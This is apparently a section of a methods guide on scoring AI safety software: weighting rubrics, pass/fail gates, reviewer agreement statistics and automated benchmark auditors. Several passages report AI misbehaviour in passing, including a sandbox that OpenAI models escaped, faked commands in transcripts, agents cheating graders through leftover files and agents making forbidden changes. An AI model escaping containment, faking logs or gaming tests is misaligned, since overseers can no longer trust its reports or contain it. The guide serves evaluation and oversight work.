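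*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* advises against a single overall grade because its rubric doesn't weight the criteria. A framework with an F for credibility, an F for robustness and five As would not deserve praise. But if an A is worth five points and an F none, its average is 25 ÷ 7, or about 3.6, between a B and a C.

In a footnote, the paper suggests weighting the scores for the three groups of criteria and multiplying them. Multiplying penalizes low scores, since a zero in one group makes the whole product zero, but the weights don't affect the ranking. If effectiveness has a weight of 3 and the others 1, every framework's product triples and the order stays the same. To make effectiveness count for more, the grader has to raise its score to a power, for example by squaring it.

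In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It graded real companies and chose weights, both of which the 2024 rubric had left to others. It assessed only what the companies commit to on paper, so a high score would not show that any particular sandbox is closed.

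### Two sandboxes with nine points each

Suppose a reviewer checks two invented sandboxes, Alder and Birch, against the same ten items. Alder fails only one item, because its installation instructions are out of date. Birch also fails only one, because a program running in it can connect to the internet. The table shows how five scoring methods treat them. For the last two methods, the reviewer scores each item from 0 to 3.

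| Method | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| One point per item | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weighted total, with isolation worth three points | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Gate on isolation, then a count of the rest | Pass, 8 of 9 | Fail |
| Minimum rule: the lowest score on any item | 1 | 0 |
| Profile of separate scores (three of the ten shown) | Isolation 3, logs 3, instructions 1 | Isolation 0, logs 3, instructions 3 |

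The weighted total ranks the sandboxes correctly, but it lets minor faults add up to equal a serious one. A third sandbox that is fully sealed but has three minor faults would score 9 of 12, the same as the sandbox with an open connection. Giving the isolation test a weight of 100 would prevent this, but the total would then show little more than whether that test passed, which a pass/fail gate shows more plainly.

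Failing a single gate rejects the software, so each gate needs a test with a clear answer, such as trying to reach an outside address from inside a sandbox. Each added gate also increases the chance of rejecting sound software. If reviewers wrongly fail a sound sandbox on any one gate 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, ten gates would reject about 40% of sound sandboxes (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Maintainers who keep losing good software this way will start to grant exceptions. The Inspect Evals register uses gates only for simple mechanical checks.

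The minimum rule doesn't require deciding which items matter most, which is both an advantage and a weakness. It doesn't work with yes-or-no items, because Alder and Birch each have one "no" and tie at zero. Even on the longer scale, if Alder had no instructions at all, it would tie with Birch. Maintainers also get no credit for improving anything except their worst item. The lowest of ten uncertain scores tends to be too low as well, because a single harsh judgement can set it. The rule suits a short list of items that are all essential, such as the routes out of a sandbox.

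A profile keeps the most information and leaves the decision to the reader. Alder is better on isolation and Birch on instructions, so the profile doesn't rank them. Alaga and colleagues warn that readers may mentally average the grades with equal weights, which would bring back the original problem. Grouping items can have the same effect. If the profile combined isolation with two other containment items, Birch would show two out of three for containment, and the open connection would be hard to spot.

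Small lookup tables can also stop good scores from cancelling out a serious harm. One scoring system in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* combines a computer system's importance to an organisation's mission with the harm its failure could do to the public. It rates irreversible harm High even if the computer system is unimportant to the mission. A table with nine cells is easy to check, but a table covering ten yes-or-no items would need 1,024 cells.

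For a sandbox, it is probably best to make isolation a pass/fail requirement and report separate scores for everything else, with no total. An open connection can harm people outside the test, and better instructions don't reduce that harm. For a refusal test such as Holdfast, the requirement could be that a model is able to fail, because a test that every model passes measures nothing.

### What belongs beside the score

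A score can mislead if it's given without the versions of the software and the scoring rules, because both change. CVSS users write a short string next to the score that gives the CVSS version, followed by the eight answers used to calculate the score. A reader who disputes one answer can change it and recalculate, as in the step from 6.1 to 7.2.

A score needs a date because it can become outdated even if the code hasn't changed. A review of the sandbox that OpenAI's models escaped might have given it full marks a week earlier, because nobody knew of the flaw. CVSS 3.1 has an optional "temporal" score for changes of this kind, but *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that people have to update it by hand. Without a date, readers may therefore take an old score as current.

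The temporal score also includes the reviewer's confidence as a multiplier. A doubtful report of a severe flaw can therefore get the same score as a certain report of a milder one, although the first calls for more investigation and the second for a repair. If a reviewer suspects a sandbox escape but hasn't proved it, the severity should stay high and the doubt should be recorded separately.

For Birch, the entry could read: "We scored commit 4e1d0a7 with the June settings on 12 June 2026, under version 2 of the criteria. It failed the isolation gate and scored 9 of 9 on the other items. Our confidence is high on isolation, because we fetched an outside web page from inside the sandbox, and low on the logs, because the operator chose which ones we saw."

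## How far do reviewers agree, and what makes them agree more?

Birch's score of nine is useful to a stranger only if another reviewer would also have given a nine. Researchers estimate how likely that is by having several people score the same material separately and comparing the results. The studies below did this with security flaws, benchmark papers, chatbot conversations and scientific analyses. None had reviewers score a sandbox, a grader or a monitor, so their figures apply to AI safety software only by analogy.

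### Four ways to measure agreement

Raw agreement, the share of items that reviewers scored the same, includes matches that happen by chance. Four common statistics correct for this in different ways.

Cohen's kappa is for two reviewers who both score every item:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two reviewers would match if each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

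Plain kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad, which makes little sense on an ordered scale, so a weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician and a machine each graded 20 medical facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. They matched on 14 and were one level apart on the other six. If a near miss counts as half, agreement rises from 70% to 85%. The agreement expected by chance, with the same weighting, was 59.5%, so weighted kappa was (0.85 − 0.595) ÷ (1 − 0.595), or 0.63, compared with 0.55 for plain kappa.

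Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. Different people may score different items, as long as every item gets the same number of scores.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, missing scores and ordered scales. It is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement), where disagreement is a distance between scores. If two scores for the same sandbox differ by 0.5 on average, and two scores picked at random from the whole set differ by 1.25 on average, alpha is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 0.6.

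The intraclass correlation, which is used for numerical scores, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. If sandbox scores have a variance of 10, of which 4 comes from real differences between sandboxes and 6 from reviewers' habits and mistakes, the intraclass correlation is 0.4. Some versions ignore a constant gap between reviewers. These are good enough for picking the best sandbox, because two reviewers rank the sandboxes identically even if one always scores a point lower. With a pass mark, however, the harsher reviewer would fail software that the other passes, so the review needs a version that counts the gap.

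The table is adapted from the guide in *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a study of how researchers report agreement when they evaluate AI agents.

| Who scores | Yes or no, or unordered categories | Ordered levels, such as 0 to 3 | Continuous measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two reviewers score every item | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation |
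| Three or more reviewers, with the same number for each item | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha |
| The number of reviewers varies, or scores are missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha |

Projects don't always follow Caban's guide. *aipsy-judge* (2026), on the psychological safety of chatbots, uses an intraclass correlation for scores from 0 to 5, where the guide would call for alpha or weighted kappa. For a small project, the choice of statistic matters less than publishing the individual scores, because anyone can then use them to calculate a different one.

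### The same 92% with two different kappas

Suppose two reviewers each pass or fail the same 100 projects. They agree on 92, and each passes four projects that the other fails. The table shows two sets of projects that fit this description.

| | Mostly sound projects | Mixed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers pass | 90 | 50 |
| Both reviewers fail | 2 | 42 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
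| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the first set, each reviewer passes 94 projects and fails six. By chance they would both pass 0.94 × 0.94 of the projects and both fail 0.06 × 0.06, so they would agree on 0.887 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. In the second set, each passes 54 and fails 46, so chance accounts for much less of the agreement.

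Some researchers regard the low kappa as partly an artefact. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha because lopsided labels, which are common in safety evaluation, can depress both statistics even when judges match often. Reporting raw agreement is sensible, but the low kappa is still a warning to anyone relying on these reviewers to catch unsafe software. In the first set, ten projects received a fail from at least one reviewer, and the reviewers agreed on only two of them.

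The low figure is also very uncertain. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.76 for the first set and from 0.73 to 0.95 for the second. The first interval is wide because so few of the set's hundred projects are failures.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can analyse biological images. An AI judge marks each agent's process against a list of yes-or-no items. To check the judge, a cell biologist marked 20 runs without seeing its answers. On the items rated critical, the two agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.52. The biologist had failed just eight of 221 critical items, and the judge also failed four of those. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the biologist on 213 of the 221, or 96%, with a kappa of zero.

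### How far reviewers agree in practice

Professional users of CVSS, a scoring system for the severity of security vulnerabilities, often disagree with their own earlier ratings. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 users to rate four vulnerabilities each. They disagreed about where an attack could come from, whether another person had to do something for it to succeed, and whether the harm crossed a security boundary. Nine months later, 59 of them volunteered to rate the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave different severity ratings.

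The 68% is a share of people, each of whom rated several vulnerabilities. If a single changed rating was enough to count, a one-in-four chance of change on each of four ratings would produce that figure (1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68). Wunder and colleagues also chose judgements that experienced users found difficult, so agreement on ordinary cases may be better. Even so, if a team repairs High findings first, asking the same person to rate the findings again could change the order of repairs.

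Wunder and colleagues found that whether users rated correctly depended more on features of CVSS, such as its unclear categories, than on their work experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of them had never read. A rating took about five minutes on average. Although 85% of users considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful, presumably because they preferred a rough ranking to none.

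Readers of AI evaluations often can't tell how closely the human or automated scorers agreed. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and counted 26 that gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. By his own categories the count should probably be 31, because five others gave only raw agreement. He chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share in the field may be lower. Five of the 55 did no rating of their own, so they had no agreement to report.

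Caban coded the papers himself and then had three language models code them independently. The four coders agreed well on which statistic a paper reported (alpha 0.83), but much less on how it had organised its raters (0.37), what kind of scale it used (0.53) and whether its statistic suited its design (0.54). Caban put the share of papers with an unsuitable, incomplete or missing statistic at 80%, while the four coders' figures ranged from 61% to 84%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations that the models supplied as evidence did not appear in the papers. The count of 26 is the most reliable result, because anyone can check it against the papers.

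Human reviewers can agree closely when they follow a strict procedure. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, had two outside coders score 11 AI benchmarks on eight questions, such as whether a benchmark tests how a model handles an unclear request. Each answer was scored 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (explicitly measured). The researchers fixed the definitions of these levels beforehand and trained the coders. For every score above zero, the coder had to copy a supporting quotation from the benchmark's paper and give its page number. The coders gave the same score in 92% of the 88 cases (kappa = 0.85).

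The 0.85 figure pools easy and hard questions. On whether a benchmark helps users check a model's output, every benchmark scored zero. On the question about unclear requests, kappa was only 0.58, because the coders had difficulty distinguishing benchmarks that only include such requests from those that measure how models handle them. A reviewer who sees only the pooled figure could put too much trust in the answer to that question.

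Reviewers agreed much less in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which measures how chatbots affect their users. For four of its criteria, panels of four or five experts each judged nine conversations as pass, borderline or fail.

| Criterion | Pairs of reviewers who gave the same verdict | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot supports a learner's own reasoning step by step | 44.4% | 0.12 |
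| It encourages real-world social connection | 70.0% | 0.50 |
| It corrects false impressions of intimacy | 73.3% | 0.52 |
| It suggests breaks or limits | 70.4% | 0.54 |

With only nine conversations per criterion and no confidence intervals, the differences between the last three rows mean little. The experts' comments are more informative. Some distinguished helping learners reason from giving them step-by-step instructions, and some asked whether "real-world" connection includes talking to other people online. They were experts in fields such as psychology and communication, so they probably disagreed because the criteria left those points open.

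The quotations and frozen definitions don't explain all of the gap between 0.85 and 0.12, because the two groups also had different tasks. Vishwarupe and colleagues' coders looked for something on a printed page, while the ImpactBench experts judged behaviour in a conversation.

### Ask about things reviewers can observe

The most consistent finding across these studies is that reviewers agree more on facts than on judgements. This was true of Caban's coders. In BIABench, the biologist and the AI judge had a kappa of 0.87 on whether an agent had understood its input, but 0.47 on whether it had chosen and used its tools well. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design genetic experiments, a second AI judge regraded the attempts. Its kappa with the original results was 0.98 for tasks that came with experimental records and 0.65 for tasks that asked for a new construct.

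Sandbox reviewers are likely to agree more on items such as "Fetch this outside address from inside. What came back?", because two reviewers who run the same command on the same machine should get the same answer.

Choosing rubric questions for high agreement can favour whatever is easiest to observe. Reviewers would agree almost perfectly on whether a project has a file named SECURITY.md. A grader's most important property is whether it measures the right thing. Assessing that will always need some judgement, but leaving it out to improve kappa would make the review worse. It is better to split the question into parts that are easy to test, such as "Does the grader reject correct answers written in an unusual way?" and "Does it accept an apology followed by instructions?", so that less is left to judgement.

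Confusing wording also lowers agreement. For *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of military planning by language models, four qualified planners graded the same 190 verdicts and split two against two on 26 of them. They agreed less on items that described a mistake. In their notes, they attributed this to the direction of the scale, since a "pass" on such an item meant that the mistake was there. The benchmark team also found and corrected thirteen items worded the wrong way round. Sandbox checklists should therefore word every item so that "yes" is the good answer.

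### Say what each score means

Anchors narrow the room for interpretation, as the frozen definitions did for Vishwarupe and colleagues' coders. Take an invented item that asks reviewers to score a sandbox's logs from 0 to 3. One reviewer gives 3 because the logs list every command. Another gives 1 because they leave out network connections. Anchors would settle it:

- 0: there are no logs.
- 1: the logs list commands.
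- 2: the logs list commands and attempted connections.
- 3: as 2, and something outside the sandbox keeps a copy.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested clearer wording in a controlled experiment, though with AI judges instead of people. Five models scored news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues against existing rubrics. The researchers found the clauses in each rubric on which the models disagreed most. One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote those clauses, adding examples of a pass and a fail where it had suitable ones. For comparison, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in each rubric in the same way.

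On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha from about 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting the others made little difference. On the medical conversations and the dialogues, no gain met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. So it helps to find where reviewers disagree before editing, but the improvement can be small or absent. Han and Kim also cite research by Huynh and colleagues on automated graders, in which representative examples and added context tended to improve agreement with people, while more complicated rubrics reduced it. Two good examples per level would probably improve agreement more than a page of definitions.

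Nearly a third of the CVSS users had never opened the documentation, so the anchors belong on the form, next to the box for the score, where reviewers are more likely to read them.

### Ask for evidence

Requiring a quotation, a command's output or a line from a log for each score makes the reviewer look before scoring and lets a second person check the score in a minute. None of these studies compared reviewers who had to supply evidence with reviewers who did not, so the effect on agreement is unproven. The argument for requiring evidence is that it makes errors easier to find. Caban required quotations and searched for each one in the source, which is how he discovered that models had invented some of them.

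The BIABench biologist passed an item only if a file from the run demonstrated it, and did not accept an agent's claim without one. The AI judge had similar instructions but passed 27% of the items that the biologist failed, including half of those about tool choice. Pan and colleagues noticed that it tended to accept the agent's own account. Human reviewers do the same when they take an operator's word that a test machine is offline.

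### Try the rubric on a few projects first

Vishwarupe and colleagues had their coders score two benchmarks before the rest, found two places where the definition of a score of 1 was unclear, and clarified both before continuing. A pilot of this size takes about a day, and it is far less trouble than discovering the same ambiguity after reviewers have scored forty projects under different readings.

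The pilot should include projects that the team expects to fail. Everyone will give two well-run sandboxes top marks, so scoring those won't show whether reviewers can tell a 1 from a 2. *aipsy-judge* makes a similar point about agreement that is high only because everyone scores near the top of the scale.

### Train reviewers and write instructions

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes RoB 2, a tool for judging how likely a clinical trial's result is to be biased. In 2020 Minozzi and colleagues reported low agreement between reviewers on the overall judgement. In a later study they wrote instructions for applying the tool to the particular review, and agreement rose. The reviewers had also had more practice by then, so the instructions may not explain all of the increase. RoB 2 already came with long general guidance, which suggests that reviewers need instructions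 specific to each review. For a test of refusals, that would mean a page on what counts as a refusal in that test.

There is less evidence that general training makes reviewers agree more. Wunder and colleagues describe earlier work by Allodi and colleagues, in which security students and professionals scored vulnerabilities more accurately than computer science students did, but still produced a wide range of scores. Reviewers seem to need some knowledge of the field, but beyond that a better rubric may help more than a longer course. Vishwarupe and colleagues trained their coders, but also gave them anchors, a pilot and a rule about evidence, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

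### Score separately, then talk

Reviewers who discuss a project before scoring it may agree only because one persuaded the other, so they should each submit their scores before talking. Separate answers also expose mistakes, as when one expert in the CVSS ranking study entered every comparison backwards.

Afterwards, the reviewers go through their differences using the anchors. Vishwarupe and colleagues' coders settled most of their differences this way, choosing the lower score in borderline cases, and a senior colleague decided two important disagreements. When reviewing a sandbox, the equivalent would be to assume the less safe interpretation until someone tests it.

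Reports should give the agreement from before the discussion, since afterwards it is 100% by construction. They should also keep the disputed items. *MA-Bench* left out the 26 tied verdicts when it measured how well an AI judge agreed with the planners' majority. That was reasonable because a tie has no majority, but it removed the hardest cases, so agreement on the remaining 164 probably looks better than it would on all 190. A third or fifth reviewer would prevent ties on yes-or-no items.

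### Add reviewers

If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging their scores cancels some of them out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much:

reliability of the average = (*k* × *r*) ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one reviewer, measured as an intraclass correlation, and *k* is the number of reviewers. In the sandbox example, *r* was 0.4, because 4 of the 10 units of variance reflected real differences. Reliability rises to 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67, with three reviewers and to 2.4 ÷ 3, or 0.8, with six. It rises because averaging leaves the real differences unchanged but divides the reviewers' share of the variance by the number of reviewers. With three reviewers, that share falls from 6 to 2, and 4 ÷ (4 + 2) is 0.67.

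Better criteria can reduce the number of reviewers a project needs. By the same formula, reaching a combined reliability of 0.8 takes sixteen reviewers if one reviewer's reliability is 0.2, six if it is 0.4, and three if it is 0.6. Rewriting a vague item usually takes less work than finding three more experts.

Some questions will stay subjective, and the main remedy for those is to add reviewers. *AUV-Bench* (2026), which collects designers' ratings of how user interfaces look, reports alphas between 0.33 and 0.43 for its eight criteria. It uses the average of several designers' ratings and reports that this is more reliable than a single designer's rating.

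Averaging does not remove errors that reviewers share. If an operator wrongly tells six reviewers that the test machines are offline, and all six believe it, their average score will contain the same mistake. Weak reviewers can also make the average less accurate. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which a panel of three AI judges agreed less with human annotators (kappa 0.43) than one of the tested judges did alone (0.57). The kappa between two people was 0.84.

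Reviewers should not average their scores on a test that has a clear result. If one of three reviewers fetches an outside web page from inside the sandbox, the sandbox is open to the internet, whatever scores the other two gave. The maintainer should repeat that reviewer's steps instead of taking a vote.

### How high is high enough?

Many papers use a scale that Landis and Koch published in the 1970s, on which a kappa above 0.41 is moderate and one above 0.61 is substantial. Caban objects that they devised it for people scoring behaviour and that it has no special authority over AI evaluation. Krippendorff is stricter, treating 0.80 as the level for firm conclusions and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones. Caban suggests 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. He presents the last two as proposals based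 on his judgement of the stakes.

The same level of agreement can be rated differently depending on the scale used to interpret it. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three AI judges scored how models behaved in safety tests. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.63 for complying with harmful requests, 0.69 for gaming the test and 0.75 for flattery. All three values count as substantial on the Landis and Koch scale, but only the last is acceptable by Caban's standard for safety scoring.

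Fixed thresholds are also a problem because kappa depends on how many of the projects are sound. The two reviewers in the table above would fail all of these thresholds on the first set and pass them all on the second, although they disagree on eight projects in each. A single kappa value also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The clinician and the machine that graded 20 facts had a weighted kappa of 0.63, but its 95% interval ran from 0.32 to 0.86, which is from poor to excellent agreement.

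For a gate, it is more useful to report kappa alongside the raw counts: how many projects both reviewers passed, how many both failed, and how many they split on. A developer can see from these counts how often a second reviewer would have reversed the result, which is 8% in both invented sets. That rate hardly matters for a documentation score, but it is too high, whatever the kappa, for a sandbox that holds a model able to attack real networks. In that case, it makes sense to send every split case to a third reviewer.

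### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Reviewers who agree may all be wrong. Han and Kim checked for this by comparing their AI judges with human experts before and after the rewriting. On the news summaries, where the judges came to agree more with one another, their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. On all three sets of material, agreement with the experts was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the others, though each difference could be due to chance. The judges had settled on a shared reading of the rubric that was no closer to the experts' reading. Human reviewers might behave differently, since they can ask the rubric's author what a clause was for, but they run the same risk if they settle the question only among themselves.

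Even a rubric that an expert applies carefully can measure the wrong thing. BIABench scores each run on how the agent worked and on whether its result matched the published study. A biologist's scores for the work had almost no correlation with the scores for the results (−0.03, over 20 runs). Five runs with nearly worthless results got between 0.74 and 0.82 out of 1 for the work. Most runs passed the critical items and failed mainly on presentation, such as a missing figure legend, so the work scores mainly reflected how tidy the reports were. Pan and colleagues tried giving more weight to the items on method, but it didn't help.

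Reviewers who work from the same faulty evidence can agree on a wrong answer. Caban notes that when AI agents are tested on unrealistic simulated users, raters can agree perfectly on transcripts that don't represent real use. Likewise, two people reading a log with faked commands, like those METR found in OpenAI's transcripts, would reach the same wrong conclusion.

The most direct way to check whether reviewers catch faults is to give them software with known faults. A team can plant three faults in a copy of a working grader and include that copy in the pilot without telling the reviewers. If both reviewers miss a planted fault, the rubric needs another item or the reviewers need more time, even if their scores agree closely. Experiments on code review use this method, and a team can reuse faults the field has already documented, such as a grader that passes an agent for doing nothing.

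## How much of the review can AI systems do?

Much of a review consists of comparing files. The reviewer reads what a task asks for, reads the test that grades it, and looks for mismatches. A language model can check every task in a benchmark this way for less than a dollar per task, far less than an expert would charge. Two research teams have built automated reviewers that do this and compared the faults these found with faults that people had found. Neither team reviewed a sandbox, a safeguard classifier or a monitor, so their results apply directly only to tasks and graders.

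### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that starts from a benchmark's name and the address of its code or data.

One AI agent collects the evidence. It downloads the code, the dataset and, if it can find it, the paper that introduced the benchmark. It works out what counts as a single task, then writes and runs a program that produces a record for each task, with the prompt, the reference answer, and the locations of the tests and reference solution. It also notes where the grading code is.

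Another agent, the auditor, examines the tasks one at a time and starts afresh for each. In the main study the auditor was Claude Opus 4.7. It opens the files itself and follows a written rubric, which asks it to imagine giving the prompt, but not the tests, to five competent developers. If most of them would write solutions that the tests reject, the task has a fault. The auditor rates its severity:

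- 0: the prompt is clear and the tests are fair.
- 1 (minor): a competent developer could work out what the tests want, but only by digging, for example through the project's history.
- 2 (major): the prompt leaves out something that no expertise can supply, or the tests check something other than what the prompt asks for.

A hard task scores 0 if its requirements are clearly stated. A vague prompt also scores 0 if anyone in the field would know the usual approach.

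The auditor has two modes. In static mode it reads only the task definition. In trajectory mode it also reads the test output and records of agents attempting the task, which can reveal problems that appear only when the task is run.

Each finding includes a category (instruction, environment or evaluation), a severity, the files that support it, an explanation of the fault and its consequences, and a suggested fix. One finding concerns a task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark that tests agents on command-line work. The agent must set up an emulated Windows computer so that other programs can send it keystrokes. The test checks for the connection at only one file path, which the prompt doesn't mention, so an agent that puts it elsewhere fails. The auditor filed this as a major instruction fault and cited the prompt and the test file. A human reviewer agreed, and the benchmark's maintainers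 had fixed the same fault without seeing the audit.

### Why a flagged rate is not a fault rate

Wang and colleagues ran the static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Among the nine fields, the rate of flagged major faults was highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2% of 3,900 tasks, and lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%. About half of the issues in the safety benchmarks concerned grading, which the researchers attributed to complicated graders, such as models acting as judges.

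The researchers checked 56 of the tool's major findings by hand and judged 73% to be exactly right and 91% at least partly right. They also compared the tool's findings with repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had made independently to 21 faults that could have confused an agent. The tool had found 14 of these faults and come close on another three.

The auditor raises false alarms and misses real faults, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out across the 168 benchmarks. The hand-reviewed findings came from twelve well-known benchmarks, none of them about safety. The 42.2% rate, the highest in the study, is therefore also one of the least tested.

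That rate is also an average over benchmarks whose individual rates vary widely. Five of the 22 safety benchmarks account for more than half of the flagged tasks. The auditor flagged 115 of 116 tasks in one benchmark (PrefCleanBench) and 197 of 200 in another (BenchmarkCards), but only 6 of 200 in a third (SAGE-Eval). When nearly every task in a benchmark is flagged, the cause is most likely either one fault in something the tasks share, such as a grader, or one misunderstanding by the auditor, repeated for each task. A maintainer could find out which by reading two or three of the findings.

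The flagged rate can also be too low. The comparison with Terminal-Bench 2's repairs used trajectory mode (and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6), whereas the headline rates come from static mode. On benchmarks that went through both, static mode gave a major flag to only about half of the tasks that trajectory mode did. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, static mode flagged 21 major and 36 minor cases, while OpenAI's engineers had found material faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks they examined. That gap is large, though the engineers' standards may have differed from the rubric's.

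Imagining five honest developers, as the rubric asks, is better for finding a grader that rejects correct work than one that accepts bad work, though the rubric does mention tests that are too broad. One of the four Terminal-Bench 2 faults that the auditor missed entirely was that an agent could cheat by using installation files left in the test environment. A team reviewing a refusal test, where lax grading hides danger, could add an instruction to imagine five developers trying to pass without doing the task.

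Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by about ten points. This alone doesn't prove the tasks were faulty, because removing the hardest tasks would also raise scores. Wang and colleagues found that trajectory mode had also flagged many tasks that the agents passed, so it wasn't simply flagging failures.

### BenchGuard

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which does the same job with a simpler setup. For each task, it sends a model a single request containing the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the environment. The request has the model check each of these and then merge duplicates, counting two findings as one fault if a single repair would fix both.

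One audit used five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench benchmark. It cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes. Auto Benchmark Audit costs about 60 cents a task with one model, or about $30 for 50 tasks.

Experts had already corrected 24 faults in 17 of the 50 tasks, and the researchers used these faults to test the models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly identified 13 of the faults. All five models together found 20 and came close on three more. The table compares the two tools, with Opus 4.6 as the auditor in every row. Figures in brackets include partial matches.

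| Known faults | Tool | Faults found | Findings that match a known fault | Matching findings per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (21) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 14 (17) | 58% (71%) | 1.0 |
| BIXBench (24) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 15 (19) | 50% (71%) | 1.05 |
| BIXBench (24) | BenchGuard | 13 (19) | 39% (68%) | 1.10 |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 10 (11) | 41% (52%) | 1.40 |
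| ScienceAgentBench (12) | BenchGuard | 10 (11) | not given (58%) | 1.64 |

The last column shows how often a tool reports the same fault more than once. A value of 1.64 means that a maintainer reads about five matching findings for every three faults. Auto Benchmark Audit reports duplicates less often, but its lead on BIXBench is two faults out of 24, too small to show that it is better.

The ScienceAgentBench rows make both tools look better than they are. Tu and colleagues compiled the list of twelve faults from their own automated audits, and the benchmark's developers then confirmed them. Any fault that automated auditing tends to miss would therefore be missing from the list. The BIXBench experts compiled their list independently, so it is a fairer test.

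The share of AI findings that match the experts' is a poor measure of precision, because a real fault that the experts overlooked counts as a mismatch. In one BIXBench task, for example, the reference solution drops two samples, which the instruction doesn't mention. All five models reported this, but the expert revision had missed it. Tu and colleagues therefore call their measure "finding alignment" and warn against reading it as precision. When they sorted the 272 unmatched findings, 24 looked like serious contradictions, and these concerned only five tasks. Most of the others were grading complaints with no demonstrated harm, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests to state things that the test environment already supplied.

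The team sorted the findings in less than an hour, which is reasonable for 50 tasks, but they knew the benchmark well. When they ran a version of the tool on a programming benchmark with 200 tasks, it produced 114 likely findings, only some of which the benchmark's maintainers had confirmed when the paper went to press. Maintainers who already receive machine-written bug reports may not want 114 more, so whoever runs the tool should sort the findings first.

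### Agents that report their doubts to a person

Inspect Evals gives agents written workflows for reviewing an evaluation. The agent reads the evaluation and lists the points it is unsure about in a file, which a person uses when making the decision. The file shows the person where to start, which helps maintainers who have only a few hours a week for reviews.

The file lists only the doubts the agent has, so it won't include mistakes the agent is confident about. BenchGuard attaches a confidence score to each finding and hides those below 0.3, but Tu and colleagues say the scores are not calibrated, so people can't assume findings scored at 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

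Some questions can't be answered from the files, such as whether a supposedly offline sandbox is really offline. An agent inside the sandbox could test this by trying to connect, but the reviewer would have to tell it to and read the result.

### A judge that agreed with itself

A reviewer also has to decide whether a grader's verdicts are right, and might want to use a model for that too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested how well this works on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark related to τ-bench. Agents handled 2,160 airline and shop conversations. The benchmark's own grader compared the final state of the database with the correct one. A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript without the correct answer, as a judge in a live service would have to.

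The judge read every transcript twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of the conversations. Nearly all the disagreement came from the judge passing conversations that the grader failed, which it did for 929 of 1,007.

Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. They agreed with the benchmark's grader on whether the agent had handled the task correctly an estimated 81.8% of the time, and with the judge 58.4% of the time. A judge that passed every conversation would have agreed with them 56.8% of the time.

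In eleven of the 120 conversations, the agent changed the database when the rules forbade any change, for example by cancelling a booking it should have refused to cancel. A judge could miss these errors because it lacked information, so Im gave it the full transcripts, then the company's policy, and then tried stronger models.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
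|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
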